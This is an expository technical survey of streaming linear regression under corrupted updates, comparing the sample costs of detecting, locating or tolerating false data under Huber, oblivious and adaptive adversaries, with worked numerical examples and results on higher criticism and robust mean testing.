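# Detecting or tolerating rare corrupted updates in streaming regression: what each costs in samples

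## Streaming regression and the kinds of corruption

Linear regression predicts a numerical response from measured inputs, such as the load on a power grid from the temperature. In streaming regression, observations arrive one at a time, and the fitting algorithm, or learner, adjusts its coefficients after each one, then moves on to the next. The usual fitting rule, least squares, is very sensitive to false data, which can come from a broken instrument or from someone who wants the fit to be wrong. Pesme and Flammarion (2020), in *Online Robust Regression via SGD on the ℓ1 loss*, mention click fraud by bots and faked ratings in recommendation systems.

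Robust statistics, the field that John Tukey and Peter Huber founded in the early 1960s, offers two ways to deal with false observations. The learner can find and discard them, or keep them and use an estimator that no small group of observations can influence much. The two approaches can need quite different amounts of data, and which needs less depends on exactly what the adversary can do. The relevant results are scattered across robust statistics, hypothesis testing, online learning and distributed optimization. The same term sometimes has different meanings in these fields, so the definitions need some care.

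### The model and one gradient step

Call each item of the stream an update. It consists of a covariate vector x, which holds d numbers, and a response y. (Where many machines share the work and send in gradients instead of raw data, the gradient is the update.) A clean update satisfies

y = ⟨x, β⟩ + noise,

where β holds the d unknown coefficients, ⟨x, β⟩ is the sum of each covariate times its coefficient, and the noise averages zero with standard deviation σ. The stream has n updates. Here is a very short one, with d = 1, a true coefficient β = 2 and σ = 0.3:

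| Update | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate x | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 | 3 | −1.5 | 1 |
| Clean response y | 2.3 | −1.9 | 3.6 | 1.2 | −4.1 | 1.5 | −0.6 | 6.2 | −3.3 | 2.1 |

The learner does not know β. It holds an estimate b, and when an update comes in it computes the residual, y − ⟨x, b⟩, which is the gap between the response and its own prediction. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard streaming method, then moves b a little way in the direction that shrinks the gap. For squared error, Haddock, Ma and Rebrova (2026), in *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent*, write the step in a form equivalent to

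new b = b + γ × residual × x,

with γ a step size that the user sets. Take γ = 0.1 and suppose that b = 1.5 when the third update arrives. The prediction is 3.0 and the residual 0.6, so b rises by 0.1 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.12, to 1.62.

If an adversary changes the third response from 3.6 to 1,000, the residual becomes 997 and b jumps by 199.4, to 200.9. The remaining seven updates are clean and each pulls b back, but it still ends at about 9.2, compared with 2.08 without the attack. Storing the stream and fitting least squares to all ten updates together would not have helped, since that gives 2.01 on the clean data and 85.9 with the altered response.

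The update rule doesn't limit the damage, because the step is proportional to the residual, which the adversary sets. Haddock and colleagues point out that averaging several updates before each step doesn't prevent this either, since one huge gradient dominates the average. Prior knowledge helps somewhat, since a learner that knew β was between −10 and 10 could cut its estimate back to 10 after the jump. Zhang and Cutkosky (2025) observe in *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization* that without such a bound, existing online algorithms do very badly even when the total corruption is tiny.

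### What clean data would deliver

The sample complexity of a task is the smallest number of updates that lets some method do it to a stated accuracy with a stated probability. For clean linear regression, theory gives the achievable error almost exactly. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) measures error as the extra squared prediction error on fresh data, averaged over streams. No estimator can guarantee an error below σ²d/(n − d + 1) for any distribution of the covariates, and the error of ordinary least squares with Gaussian covariates is σ²d/(n − d − 1). Both are close to σ²d/n when n is much larger than d.

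The square root, σ√(d/n), is the clean error rate, which serves as the benchmark below. With 20 coefficients, σ = 0.3 and 10,000 updates, it is about 0.013. Reaching an error of α takes about dσ²/α² updates, so halving the error takes four times the data.

When the data are clean, seeing each update only once adds little error. According to *Non-strongly-convex smooth stochastic approximation with convergence rate O(1/n)* (2013), if SGD uses a constant step size and returns the average of its successive estimates, it reaches the same σ²d/n term, which no algorithm can improve. The single pass matters more when data are corrupted, because a learner without the memory to store old updates cannot re-examine one it accepted early on.

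### What the adversary knows

Suppose an adversary controls one of the ten updates in the example stream, so the count is k = 1 and the fraction is ε = k/n = 0.1. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) describes three models of such an adversary, from weakest to strongest.

In *Huber contamination*, the adversary chooses a distribution of false updates beforehand. Each update then comes from that distribution with probability ε, independently of the others, and from the clean model otherwise. The adversary might choose a response of 1,000, but chance determines which updates are false and how many there are. At ε = 0.1, ten updates include no false ones about 35% of the time and two or more about 26% of the time. *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) notes that the expected number of false updates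 among n is εn, but the actual number is not capped at εn.

An *oblivious* adversary also commits before the clean data are drawn, but it chooses the positions and values itself and can coordinate them. It could put 1,000 in position 3 or, if it can corrupt two updates, make them agree with each other. It may know the algorithm and the distribution of the clean data, but not the actual draws.

An *adaptive* adversary reads the clean stream before corrupting it, a model often called strong contamination. In the table, it could single out update 8, where x = 3, because lowering that response by 3 moves the least-squares slope by 0.38. The same change to update 4, where x = 0.5, moves the slope by 0.06. An adaptive adversary also removes a clean update of its choice each time it overwrites one, whereas a Huber adversary can only add points. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic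 Statistics* (2024) stresses this difference.

It is a strong assumption that an attacker working in real time can read the whole stream in advance. Jiang, Bai and Li (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped SGD with Linear Decay*, use a causal adversary, which sees the past and the current clean gradient but nothing later, so at update 3 it could not know that update 8 would be a better target.

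Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, show that any method that withstands an oblivious adversary can be made to withstand its adaptive counterpart, despite the latter's extra knowledge, by collecting a larger sample and running the method on a random subset of it. But their general guarantee lets the larger sample grow with the fourth power of the original one, so for a method that uses 1,000 updates it would contain a trillion or more, which is impractical for a stream. Regression probably needs far fewer additional samples. Canonne and colleagues report that robust estimation problems, including linear regression, appear to need the same number of samples against both adversaries, but that testing whether a mean is zero does not follow this pattern.

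Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, and Pesme and Flammarion use "oblivious" for a weaker kind of corruption, in which the false responses are independent of the covariates. "Covariate-independent corruption" is a clearer name for this.

### What the adversary can alter

Some adversaries can falsify only the response, for example when the learner measures the covariates itself. Others can falsify the covariates too, and *RobustLDS* (2026) defines both Huber and strong contamination for regression this way.

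The difference shows up with a more robust fitting rule than least squares. Least absolute deviations, also called median regression, minimizes the sum of the absolute residuals. It gives a slope of 2.07 on the clean example stream, 2.07 when the third response is changed to 1,000, and 2.05 when the fourth is changed to −1,000. But if the adversary changes the whole fourth update from (0.5, 1.2) to (20, −40), the slope becomes −2, because the false covariate of 20 outweighs the other nine, whose absolute values sum to 13. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that this estimator's error is unbounded under Huber contamination of whole pairs, even with a single coefficient.

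Clean covariates are not always enough, however. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple counterexample in which 90% of the covariates are 0 and the rest are 1. Only the responses paired with a 1 carry information about β, so an adversary that can choose which 10% of the responses to falsify will choose those. The learner then cannot tell β = R from β = −R, however large R is and however long the stream. An adversary that corrupts random positions but can alter covariates gets the same result by changing zeros to ones and attaching responses of the wrong sign. Much of the theory avoids such cases by assuming that the clean covariates are well spread out, typically Gaussian.

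### A few bad updates, or a fixed share of them

"Sparse" corruption can mean two things, which behave quite differently as the stream grows. The number of bad updates, k, may stay fixed or grow more slowly than the stream length n. For example, there may be ten bad updates whether the stream has a thousand updates or a million. Alternatively, the fraction of bad updates, ε, may be small but constant, such as one in a hundred, however long the stream runs.

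Take the constant fraction first. With Gaussian covariates and Huber contamination of whole pairs, the best achievable error is of order

σ(√(d/n) + ε),

a rate that Diakonikolas and colleagues trace to a 2020 paper by Gao. The first term is the clean rate and shrinks with n. The second does not contain n at all. For d = 20 and ε = 0.01 the two are equal at n = d/ε² = 200,000, and from there on extra data brings the total down by no more than half. What remains is the error floor. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) gives the same d/ε² as a sufficient number of samples for reaching an error of order σε under strong contamination, though with an estimator that takes exponential time.

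The floor exists because two different slopes can fit the same corrupted data. Suppose the covariates are standard normal, with σ = 0.3 and ε = 0.1. Clean streams with β = 2.0 and β = 2.1 then overlap so much that an adversary can make the two mixtures identical by adding suitable false updates to each. More data gives a more precise estimate of the mixture, but the mixture is consistent with both slopes. An adversary limited to a fixed count k cannot do this as the stream grows, because the number of false updates needed is proportional to n.

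For a fixed number of corruptions k, ε in the formula becomes k/n. This corruption term falls faster than the clean term √(d/n) as n grows, and it stays below the clean term when k is less than √(dn), which is about 450 for d = 20 and n = 10,000. The constants omitted from the formula would shift that threshold.

Jiang and colleagues find the same split for clipped SGD, which caps the length of every gradient. Their theorem covers smooth convex losses in general and requires the learner to know an upper bound on k. When the gradient noise has finite variance, the main corruption term in the excess loss grows as √(k/n). With ten bad gradients, √(k/n) falls from 0.1 at n = 1,000 to 0.01 at n = 100,000, but with one percent bad gradients it stays at 0.1 however long the stream is. Their lower bound has the same dependence on k/n, so under these assumptions no algorithm can eliminate the error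 caused by a fixed fraction of bad gradients.

The error floor can disappear when the adversary has less power. According to *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025), the error can go to zero under covariate-independent corruption even when most of the updates are false. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the floor also disappears when the covariates are clean and every response has the same probability ε of being false, even if the false value depends on the covariate. The improvement is very slow, because the ε in the rate becomes ε/√log(nε²/d + e). For d = 20 and ε = 0.1, going from a million updates to a billion raises the divisor only from 2.5 to 3.6. They also give evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve even this rate. The floor returns if the adversary can concentrate its false responses on covariates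 it chooses.

### Throwing suspects out, or holding them down

Haddock and colleagues sort the existing defences into those that select, remove or reweight updates, those that combine many gradients into one robust estimate, and those that limit the effect of any single update. For a learner that handles one update at a time, the main choice is how to use a threshold τ, measured in units of σ. When an update's residual exceeds τσ, the learner can discard the update or clip it, which means keeping the update but treating its residual as τσ.

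With τ = 3, the limit is 0.9. In the earlier example, where b = 1.5 and the false response is 1,000, the attack then does little harm whether the update is discarded or clipped. Discarding leaves b at 1.5, and clipping moves it to 1.68, or to 1.32 if the false response is −1,000.

Both defenses slow learning even when nobody attacks. On the clean stream, starting from b = 0, plain SGD ends at 2.05. The clipping learner reaches only 1.18, so it needs more samples to get to the same estimate. The discarding learner ends at 0.03 because it rejects nine of the ten updates, all of them clean. The residuals were large because the estimate was poor, but the rule treats them the same as residuals from an attack. Each rejection of a clean update is a false discard. A looser threshold would avoid many false discards but allow missed attacks, which are false updates that stay under the limit and are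 applied at full strength.

A better starting estimate would help both learners, but getting one usually means holding a batch of updates in memory and fitting them robustly. Screening also takes computation. The filter that Haddock and colleagues study works on a stored dataset and evaluates the loss of several data points for each one it uses. In their experiments, the most cautious setting, which always picks the point with the smallest loss, often stalled because the model already fitted the points it picked. Discarding updates is also harder in principle, because the learner has to identify which ones are false. This is harder than detecting that some are false, and the learner may be able to produce an accurate estimate without doing either.

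## Detecting, locating and correcting corrupted updates

The gap between detecting false updates and identifying them is easiest to measure without noise, when σ = 0 and every clean response equals ⟨x, β⟩ exactly. Suppose an adversary can alter up to k of the n responses, and any d of the covariate vectors are linearly independent, as Gaussian covariates are with probability 1. Then any d clean updates determine β.

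### Exact counts without noise

The covariate vectors form the rows of a matrix X, so Xu lists the predictions from coefficients u. If u is not zero, Xu contains at most d − 1 zeros, because only the zero vector is orthogonal to d linearly independent rows. Two different coefficient vectors β and β′ therefore make the same prediction for at most d − 1 updates, since their predictions differ by X(β′ − β).

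With n ≥ d + k updates, the learner can always detect an alteration by checking whether any coefficients fit all n responses. At least n − k ≥ d of the responses are unaltered, so a wrong β′ that fit all n would have to agree with β on at least d of them. A wrong β′ can agree with β on at most d − 1, so it cannot fit all n.

If n ≥ d + 2k, the learner can always recover β by choosing the coefficients that fit the most responses. The true β fits at least n − k responses. A wrong β′ fits at most d − 1 unaltered responses and k altered ones, for a total of at most d + k − 1, which is less than n − k. The altered responses are then the ones that β does not fit, so locating and correcting take the same number of updates when there is no noise.

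Neither count can be lowered. For d = 10 and k = 3, they are 13 and 16. With only 12 updates, the adversary can pick a β′ that agrees with β on nine of them and change the other three responses to match β′. All 12 then fit β′ perfectly, so the learner can't detect the corruption. With 15 updates, the adversary can pick a β′ that agrees with β on nine and change three of the other six responses to match β′. β and β′ then each fit 12 responses, so the learner can detect the corruption but can't tell which three responses are false. With 16 updates, β fits at least 13 responses and any other candidate fits at most 12, so the learner can identify β.

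The extra k updates are needed because an attacker may coordinate the false values. If the three false values were independent random draws from a continuous distribution, 14 updates would almost surely be enough, because β would fit 11 of them and no other coefficients would fit more than 10.

In *Decoding by Linear Programming*, Candes and Tao (2004) treat this as an error-correcting code over the real numbers. They multiply the responses by a matrix F chosen so that FX = 0, which removes β and leaves n − d equations, or checks, that involve only the errors. The example with 13 updates has three checks, and at least one fails if any response is false. Finding the false responses means finding the error vector with the fewest nonzero entries that explains the failed checks. Candes, Rudelson and colleagues give the limit d + 2k in *Error Correction via Linear Programming* and note that it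 rules out recovery whenever more than half of the responses are false, however long the stream.

Detection also suits a stream better than correction does. The learner can solve for the coefficients β from the first d updates, keep only that solution, and raise an alarm at the first later response that doesn't fit it. Recovering β at the limit of d + 2k updates requires searching through sets of stored updates. The number of sets to consider grows from 560 for 16 updates with three false ones to more than 10¹³⁹ for 1,000 updates with 100 false ones.

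The previous section's median regression, which minimizes the sum of absolute residuals, avoids the search but needs some extra data. For Gaussian covariates, Candes and colleagues prove that it recovers β exactly, with high probability, once n exceeds d by a constant times k log(n/k). Their explicit guarantees cover only about one false response in 3,000 when n = 2d. In Candes and Tao's experiments, the method recovered β with up to about 17% of the responses false when n = 2d, and about 34% when n = 4d. The limit n ≥ d + 2k allows 25% and 37.5% in these cases. Experiments can't cover every pattern of corruption, so they don't establish that the method withstands the worst one.

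The counting argument also holds if the adversary can rewrite covariates, as long as the clean covariate vectors stay linearly independent in the same sense, because a wrong β′ still fits at most d − 1 clean updates and k false ones. Median regression loses its guarantee in this case, as the altered pair (20, −40) in the previous section showed, so the exhaustive search gives protection that median regression does not.

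### Rare and weak shifts

Noise makes every residual nonzero, so the learner can no longer count exact fits. It can still handle large false values. *Highly robust error correction by convex programming* bounds the error of a linear-programming method under small random noise, relative to the ideal fit on data without gross errors, when gross errors are few. False responses are difficult to handle when they differ from clean ones by an amount comparable to the noise.

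The standard model for these cases comes from Ingster's work in the late 1990s and from *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004). It leaves out the covariates and starts from n residuals, measured in units of σ. Clean residuals are independent standard normal draws. A fraction ε = n^(−s) of the residuals are corrupted by an added shift of √(2r log n), where log is the natural logarithm. The exponent s measures how rare the corruption is, and r measures how strong it is. As s rises from 1/2 to 1, the number of corrupted residuals falls from √n to one. The shift is on the scale of √(2 log n) because the largest of n clean residuals is about that size.

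Each task has a critical r. Some method succeeds with probability approaching 1 as n grows if r is above this value, and the methods covered by the theorem fail if r is below it. The last column gives the critical shift, in standard deviations, for n = 1,000,000 and s = 0.75, when about 32 residuals are corrupted.

| Task | Critical r | Critical r at s = 0.75 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect that some residuals are shifted | s − 1/2 for s ≤ 3/4; (1 − √(1 − s))² for s ≥ 3/4 | 0.25 | 2.6 |
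| Locate most, with few false discards among those flagged | s | 0.75 | 4.6 |
| Locate most, with no false discards | 1 | 1 | 5.3 |
| Locate all, with no false discards | (1 + √(1 − s))² | 2.25 | 7.9 |

*Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (Jin and Ke, 2014) brings together the boundaries for detecting shifts, locating most of them and locating all of them. The value r = 1 comes from *Phase Transitions in Genome-wide Association Studies and Categorical Variable Screenings* (2019). That paper also corrects an earlier one, which gave r = 1 as the condition for locating all the shifts and left the proof as an exercise.

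To locate corrupted updates without discarding any clean ones, the threshold has to be about as high as the largest clean residual, which is around √(2 log n) = 5.3 for a million residuals. Most shifted residuals exceed this threshold once the shift is larger than 5.3. To catch all 32, the threshold also has to lie below the smallest of them, which noise lowers by about √(2 log 32) = 2.6, so the shift has to be about 5.3 + 2.6 = 7.9. If a few false discards are acceptable, the threshold can be lowered until the clean residuals above it are about to outnumber the corrupted ones, which gives r = s.

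Detection works with weaker shifts because it pools evidence from many residuals, so a surplus of large ones can be convincing even if no single one is. Suppose the 32 corrupted residuals have a shift of 4. About ten of them will exceed 4.5, and so will about 3.4 of a million clean residuals by chance. Fewer than one clean stream in 10,000 would produce thirteen or more residuals above 4.5, so finding thirteen is a clear sign of corruption. But discarding everything above 4.5 would remove only about a third of the corrupted residuals, along with about three clean ones.

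*Fundamental Limits of Exact Support Recovery in High Dimensions* (Gao and Stoev, 2018) converts the gaps into sample sizes for this value of s. If the learner could measure each residual repeatedly and average the results, locating most of the shifts would take three times as many measurements as detecting them, and locating all would take nine times as many. In an ordinary stream each update arrives once, so these factors apply only if the learner can get repeated measurements affected by the same corruption.

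More updates of the usual kind help the learner detect corruption but not locate it. Klaus and Strimmer (2011), in *Signal Identification for Rare and Weak Features*, restate the condition for locating most shifts as ε ≥ exp(−shift²/2), which does not depend on n. For example, if ε = 0.001 and the shift is 2, then among 1.5 million residuals the number above 4 is about five standard deviations larger than in a clean stream, so the learner can be sure that some are corrupted. But by Klaus and Strimmer's calculation, a residual has to exceed 4.45 before it is more likely to be corrupted than clean, and only 0.7% of the corrupted ones do. A billion more residuals would improve the learner's estimates of how many are corrupted and how large the shift is, but would not help it decide whether a particular residual of 2.5 is corrupted.

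### Higher criticism

A likelihood ratio test compares how probable the data are with and without the corruption, but it requires both ε and the shift, and neither is usually known. The higher criticism statistic reaches the same detection boundary without requiring either.

Donoho and Jin trace higher criticism to a story that John Tukey told his students in 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 hypothesis tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results was itself significant. Higher criticism does this at many significance levels and takes the largest score.

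To apply it, the learner first converts each residual into a p-value, the probability that a clean residual would be at least as large. For each level α up to some maximum, it compares the fraction of p-values at or below α with α, which is the fraction to expect from clean data. It then divides by the standard error and takes the maximum over α:

HC = max over α of √n × (fraction of p-values ≤ α, minus α) / √(α(1 − α)).

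On clean data, HC grows slowly with n, roughly as √(2 log log n), which is 2.3 for a million residuals. A value well above that is evidence of corruption. A learner can approximate HC without storing the stream by counting how many residuals exceed each of a range of thresholds.

Checking many levels matters because the best one depends on the unknown shift and can be well above it. Donoho and Jin simulated a million residuals, of which 1,000 had a shift of 2.04. About 20,900 clean residuals exceed 2.04, with a standard deviation of 143, and the corruption adds about 480, for a score of 3.4. At twice the shift, 4.07, only about 23 clean residuals remain and the corruption adds 21, for a score of 4.3. The score is higher there because the number of clean residuals falls faster than the number of corrupted ones.

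The same calculation explains the formula for the detection boundary. Ignoring logarithmic factors, about n^(1−q) clean residuals exceed a height of √(2q log n), and this count fluctuates by about its square root. About n^(1−s−(√q−√r)²) corrupted residuals also exceed it. The ratio of the corrupted count to the fluctuation is largest at q = 4r, where the height is twice the shift and the ratio equals n^(r−(s−1/2)). This grows with n exactly when r > s − 1/2. Once r exceeds 1/4, twice the shift lies beyond the largest clean residual. Looking further out than √(2 log n) then gains nothing, and the formula changes to (1 − √(1 − s))². For s ≥ 3/4, a test that uses only the largest residual reaches the same boundary, but for more numerous, weaker shifts it needs a larger r than higher criticism does.

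Cai and Wu (2018), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, note that most tests based on empirical moments, such as the variance, have no power here because so few residuals are shifted. They also extend the theory to non-Gaussian noise and to shifts of unequal size. If each shift is √(2r log n) times a random factor, the factor's largest possible value determines whether detection is possible.

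These boundaries hold in the limit as n goes to infinity, and they can be inaccurate for a million residuals. At the critical shift of 2.6 in the table, the surplus of large residuals is only about half a standard deviation at any height, which no test could distinguish from chance. Donoho and Jin give a more extreme case, with s = 1/2 and r = 0.05, in which corruption is detectable in theory. But its expected score at the most informative height is only 1.6 at n = 10⁶, below the clean level of 2.3, and 2.3 at n = 10¹⁰, still below the clean level of 2.5.

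The smallest p-value also causes a practical problem, because on clean data it alone pushes the score above 5 about 4% of the time. Donoho and Jin therefore recommend ignoring p-values below 1/n, which has no downside in the limit of large n and, in their experience, helped considerably with samples of moderate size.

### The cost of missing a weak shift

In this model, the undetected shifts barely affect the learner's estimate. Suppose the learner averages the million residuals, as it would to estimate a constant term. About 32 shifts of 2.6 add 83 to the sum and 0.000083 to the average. The sampling error of the average is 1/√n = 0.001, so the undetected corruption moves the average by about 8% of one standard error. Even shifts of 7.9, large enough for the learner to locate every one, would move it by only a quarter of a standard error. Moving it by a full standard error would take an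 obvious shift, of about 32, in each of the 32 corrupted residuals.

More frequent corruption does more harm, but only up to a point. It moves the average by n^(1/2−s) × √(2r log n) times the sampling error. For s between 1/2 and 3/4, the detection boundary is r = s − 1/2, where this multiple equals e^(−x)√(2x) with x = (s − 1/2) log n. The multiple never exceeds 0.61 for any n, so shifts below the detection boundary move the average by less than its sampling error throughout this range.

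Clean residuals average zero, so the learner can use the average residual to test for corruption. The learner can detect shifts that move this average by many standard errors without a more elaborate statistic. Trying to find weak shifts as well would gain almost nothing for this purpose, and would discard clean residuals.

The argument assumes that the learner knows the distribution of clean residuals, including their mean and standard deviation. While the learner is still estimating β, each residual includes an added error of ⟨x, β − b⟩, where b is the current estimate. *Detection boundary in sparse regression* (Ingster, Tsybakov and Verzelen, 2018) finds the same detection constants in linear regression, but for testing whether a few of many coefficients differ from zero rather than whether someone has shifted a few responses. In that problem, an unknown noise variance leaves the detection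 boundary unchanged when very few coefficients are nonzero and raises it substantially when more are.

The model also assumes independent residuals, but locating all the shifts doesn't require this. Gao and Stoev prove that a simple threshold works above the boundary however the errors depend on one another, provided that each has the same light-tailed distribution. More restrictively, the model assumes that the adversary adds the same shift to residuals chosen without regard to their values. An adaptive adversary could instead change residuals near −1.3 to 1.3. Each would still move by 2.6, but none would end up unusually large, so counting large residuals would not detect these changes.

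### Corruption that looks like clean data

An adaptive adversary that controls enough updates can make a corrupted stream look exactly like a clean one. In the simplest regression, the only covariate always equals 1, so β is the mean of the responses. If the true β is 0, the clean responses are N(0, σ²), normal with mean 0 and variance σ². The adversary can turn the stream into independent draws from N(0.025σ, σ²) by replacing 1% of the responses.

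It does this by moving probability from where there is too much to where there is too little. The two bell curves cross at 0.0125σ. Below that point the clean curve is higher, so the adversary has to remove some responses there. It replaces a response of −σ with probability 2.5%, a response of −2σ with probability 4.9%, and in general a response y with whatever probability brings the clean curve down to the target. It draws each replacement from the region above 0.0125σ, in proportion to the gap between the curves. The total it has to move is the area between the curves on one side of the crossing point, which is 0.997% of the responses. (The exact number replaced varies by chance. An adversary with a strict limit of 10,000 in a million would aim for 0.024σ, to be safe.)

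No test can detect this, whatever statistic it uses and however long the stream. Cai and Wu use the standard identity that, for two hypotheses, the smallest sum of false-alarm and miss probabilities any test can achieve is 1 minus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two hypotheses assign to the same event. Here one hypothesis is a clean stream with β = 0.025σ and the other is a corrupted stream with β = 0. Both give the same distribution, so the distance is zero and the two error probabilities sum to at least 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

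If the learner knew that β was 0, it would detect the attack, because after a million updates the average would be 25 standard errors from zero. The attack goes undetected because the learner is trying to estimate β and has no known value to compare the average with. The earlier argument that undetectable shifts are harmless relied on that comparison, so it does not apply here.

The same construction gives the size of the error floor. If the true mean β were 0.05σ, the adversary could reverse its method and lower the observed mean to 0.025σ, again by replacing 1% of the responses. The learner would then see identical data whether β was 0 or 0.05σ. Its best answer is 0.025σ, which is wrong by 0.025σ either way, because any other answer has a larger error in at least one of the two cases. For small ε, the unavoidable error is about 2.5εσ.

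With real covariates, the adversary can leave x alone and apply the method to each response separately, turning responses centred on ⟨x, β⟩ into responses centred on ⟨x, β′⟩. For a given x, it has to replace a fraction of about 0.4|⟨x, β′ − β⟩|/σ of the responses. Averaged over standard normal covariates, this fraction is ‖β′ − β‖/(πσ). An adversary that controls a fraction ε of the updates can therefore disguise a displacement of πεσ, or 0.031σ at ε = 0.01. By the same two-sided argument, no learner can guarantee a smaller error. With d = 20, the clean error rate falls to that level at about n = 20,000, rather than the 200,000 estimated from the formula without constants.

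This attack requires the adversary to choose which updates to alter, because it has to replace more responses where |⟨x, β′ − β⟩| is large. If every response has the same probability ε of being false, the adversary can't replace enough responses at those covariates to hide the difference between β and β′. The difference remains detectable there, which is why the case that Diakonikolas and colleagues analysed has no error floor.

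When the number of false updates k is fixed, the disguised displacement matches the clean error rate at k = √(dn)/π. With d = 20 and n = 10,000, that is about 142 false updates, a third of the earlier rough figure of 450.

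## Sample counts for testing and for estimating under corruption

The attack just described works because β is unknown, but the learner often has a value worth checking, which is its own current estimate b. Earlier missed attacks may have pushed b away from β. On fresh updates, the learner can test whether β − b is zero or has length at least α, where α is the smallest displacement worth acting on. (All lengths below are in units of σ, so σ = 1.)

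The test checks whether the parameters are displaced, not whether any updates are corrupted. Some of the fresh updates may be corrupted too, and these can cause a positive result when b is right or prevent one when b is wrong.

On clean data, the test needs far fewer updates than estimating β again, so a learner could test often and re-estimate only after an alarm.

### Testing a mean on clean data

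The theory is most complete for a simpler problem than regression, in which each update is a vector of d independent normal variables with variance 1 and mean vector μ, and the learner has to decide whether μ = 0 or ‖μ‖ ≥ α. Regression gradients resemble such vectors because residual × x has mean β − b when the covariates are standard normal. But gradients are not normally distributed, so theorems about means are only a guide to regression.

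Canonne and colleagues give the sample counts for uncorrupted data. Estimating μ to within α takes about d/α² samples, and testing takes about √d/α². For d = 10,000 and α = 0.1, that is 1,000,000 samples to estimate and 10,000 to test. These figures omit constants and logarithmic factors, as do those below unless otherwise stated.

The test averages the vectors and raises an alarm if the average is too long. With n = 50,000 vectors of d = 10,000 coordinates each and μ = 0, the squared length of the average is about d/n = 0.2, with a standard deviation of √(2d)/n = 0.0028. If μ has length 0.1, the expected squared length rises by 0.01, or 3.5 standard deviations. The average is still too inaccurate to serve as an estimate of μ, because its typical error is √0.2 = 0.45, more than four times the length of μ. The test works because the squared length sums the squared errors of all 10,000 coordinates,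 and this sum is much more predictable than any single error.

Very little corruption defeats this test. With 10,000 vectors, the squared length of the average is about 1, and a mean of length 0.1 again adds 0.01. An adversary that sees the data can replace one vector with a vector of length 100 that points the same way as the sum of the others. This raises the squared length by 0.02, twice as much as a real displacement does. Pointing the false vector the opposite way lowers the squared length by 0.02, which hides a real displacement. With 50,000 vectors, it takes about six false ones to match the effect of the displacement. Discarding unusually long vectors doesn't help, because clean vectors are also about √d = 100 long.

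### What it costs to withstand an adaptive adversary

The false vector does stand out along the direction of the sum, where its component is 100 and a clean vector's is about 1, give or take 1. A learner can check for this, so a careful adversary spreads the change over many vectors. If it controls 100 of the 10,000 vectors and makes each one's component one unit larger than usual, the total effect is the same and no single vector stands out. The group doesn't stand out either, because the 100 largest components among 10,000 clean vectors all exceed the average by more than 2.3.

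In general, this attack changes the squared length of the average by about ε√(d/n). The test needs that to be smaller than α², the effect of a real displacement, which gives n > dε²/α⁴. The full count against an adaptive adversary is

max(√d/α², dε²/α⁴).

Canonne and colleagues take this result from Shyam Narayanan's 2022 work. In their simplified version of his test, the learner searches for a subset of (1 − ε)n vectors in which no small group aligns with the rest more than clean vectors would, then applies the length test to that subset. The subset may still contain false vectors, but the learner doesn't need to identify them, because any two subsets that pass the check give nearly the same length.

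The two terms in the formula are equal at ε = α/d^(1/4), which is 0.01 in the example. Below that fraction, robustness increases the required sample size by at most constant and logarithmic factors. At the clean sample size n = √d/α², this fraction is √n false vectors, or 100 in 10,000.

The test therefore needs no extra samples to handle a fixed number of false vectors k until k exceeds d^(1/4)/α, which is again 100. For larger k, setting ε = k/n in the second term gives n = (dk²/α⁴)^(1/3). With 300 false vectors, the test needs about 21,000 samples, still far fewer than the million that estimation needs.

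### What secrecy buys

An oblivious adversary can't aim its vectors at the sum of the clean ones, because it chooses them before that sum exists. In 10,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a direction fixed in advance and a random one is typically about 0.01. When 100 of 10,000 vectors are false, this small cosine cuts the effect of the attack to about a tenth.

The adversary has two other options. It can make the false vectors lean towards one another, which lengthens their sum. Or, if the true mean is μ, it can give each false vector a component of about −α/ε along μ, so that the false vectors cancel the mean of the clean ones. With enough samples, the length test works despite the cancellation. With fewer, the learner can instead look at how much the vectors vary along the direction of their sum, since the cancelling vectors lie far to one side. Taking all this into account,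 Canonne and colleagues prove that the count against an oblivious adversary is

max(√d/α², dε³/α⁴, min(d^(2/3)ε^(2/3)/α^(8/3), dε/α²)).

The table evaluates both formulas for α = 0.1.

| Task | d = 10,000, ε = 0.01 | d = 10,000, ε = 0.05 | d = 100 million, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, clean data | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Test, oblivious adversary | 10,000 | 29,000 | 4.6 million |
| Test, adaptive adversary | 10,000 | 250,000 | 100 million |
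| Estimate, either adversary | 1 million | 1 million | 10 billion |

No test could achieve the robust counts in the column for ε = 0.05, which is included to show how the formulas compare. The previous section's method of moving probability changes a mean of 0 to a mean of 0.1 by replacing 4% of the samples, so an adversary who controls 5% can make the two cases identical. If the adversary can corrupt samples in both cases, 2% is enough. The theorems exclude this by requiring ε to be smaller than α by a logarithmic factor. For d = 10,000 and α = 0.1, corruption therefore requires no extra samples at about 1% but makes the test impossible at 2%. The range between these limits widens as d grows, because only the lower limit falls.

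The sample counts for the two adversaries differ because the adaptive one sees the data, not because it can remove clean samples of its choice. Canonne and colleagues show that the adaptive count stays the same even if that adversary can only add samples. They suggest that keeping training data secret could partly defend against poisoning.

A practical learner probably can't benefit from the oblivious count, because the test that achieves it relies on a search that takes too long to run. Canonne and colleagues prove that a large class of efficient algorithms, those that evaluate a low-degree polynomial of the data, needs dε²/α⁴ samples even under Huber contamination. This is strong evidence, though not a proof, that no fast algorithm does better. They also give a quadratic-time algorithm that achieves the adaptive count. So a learner with limited computing time should expect to need the adaptive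 count whatever the adversary knows.

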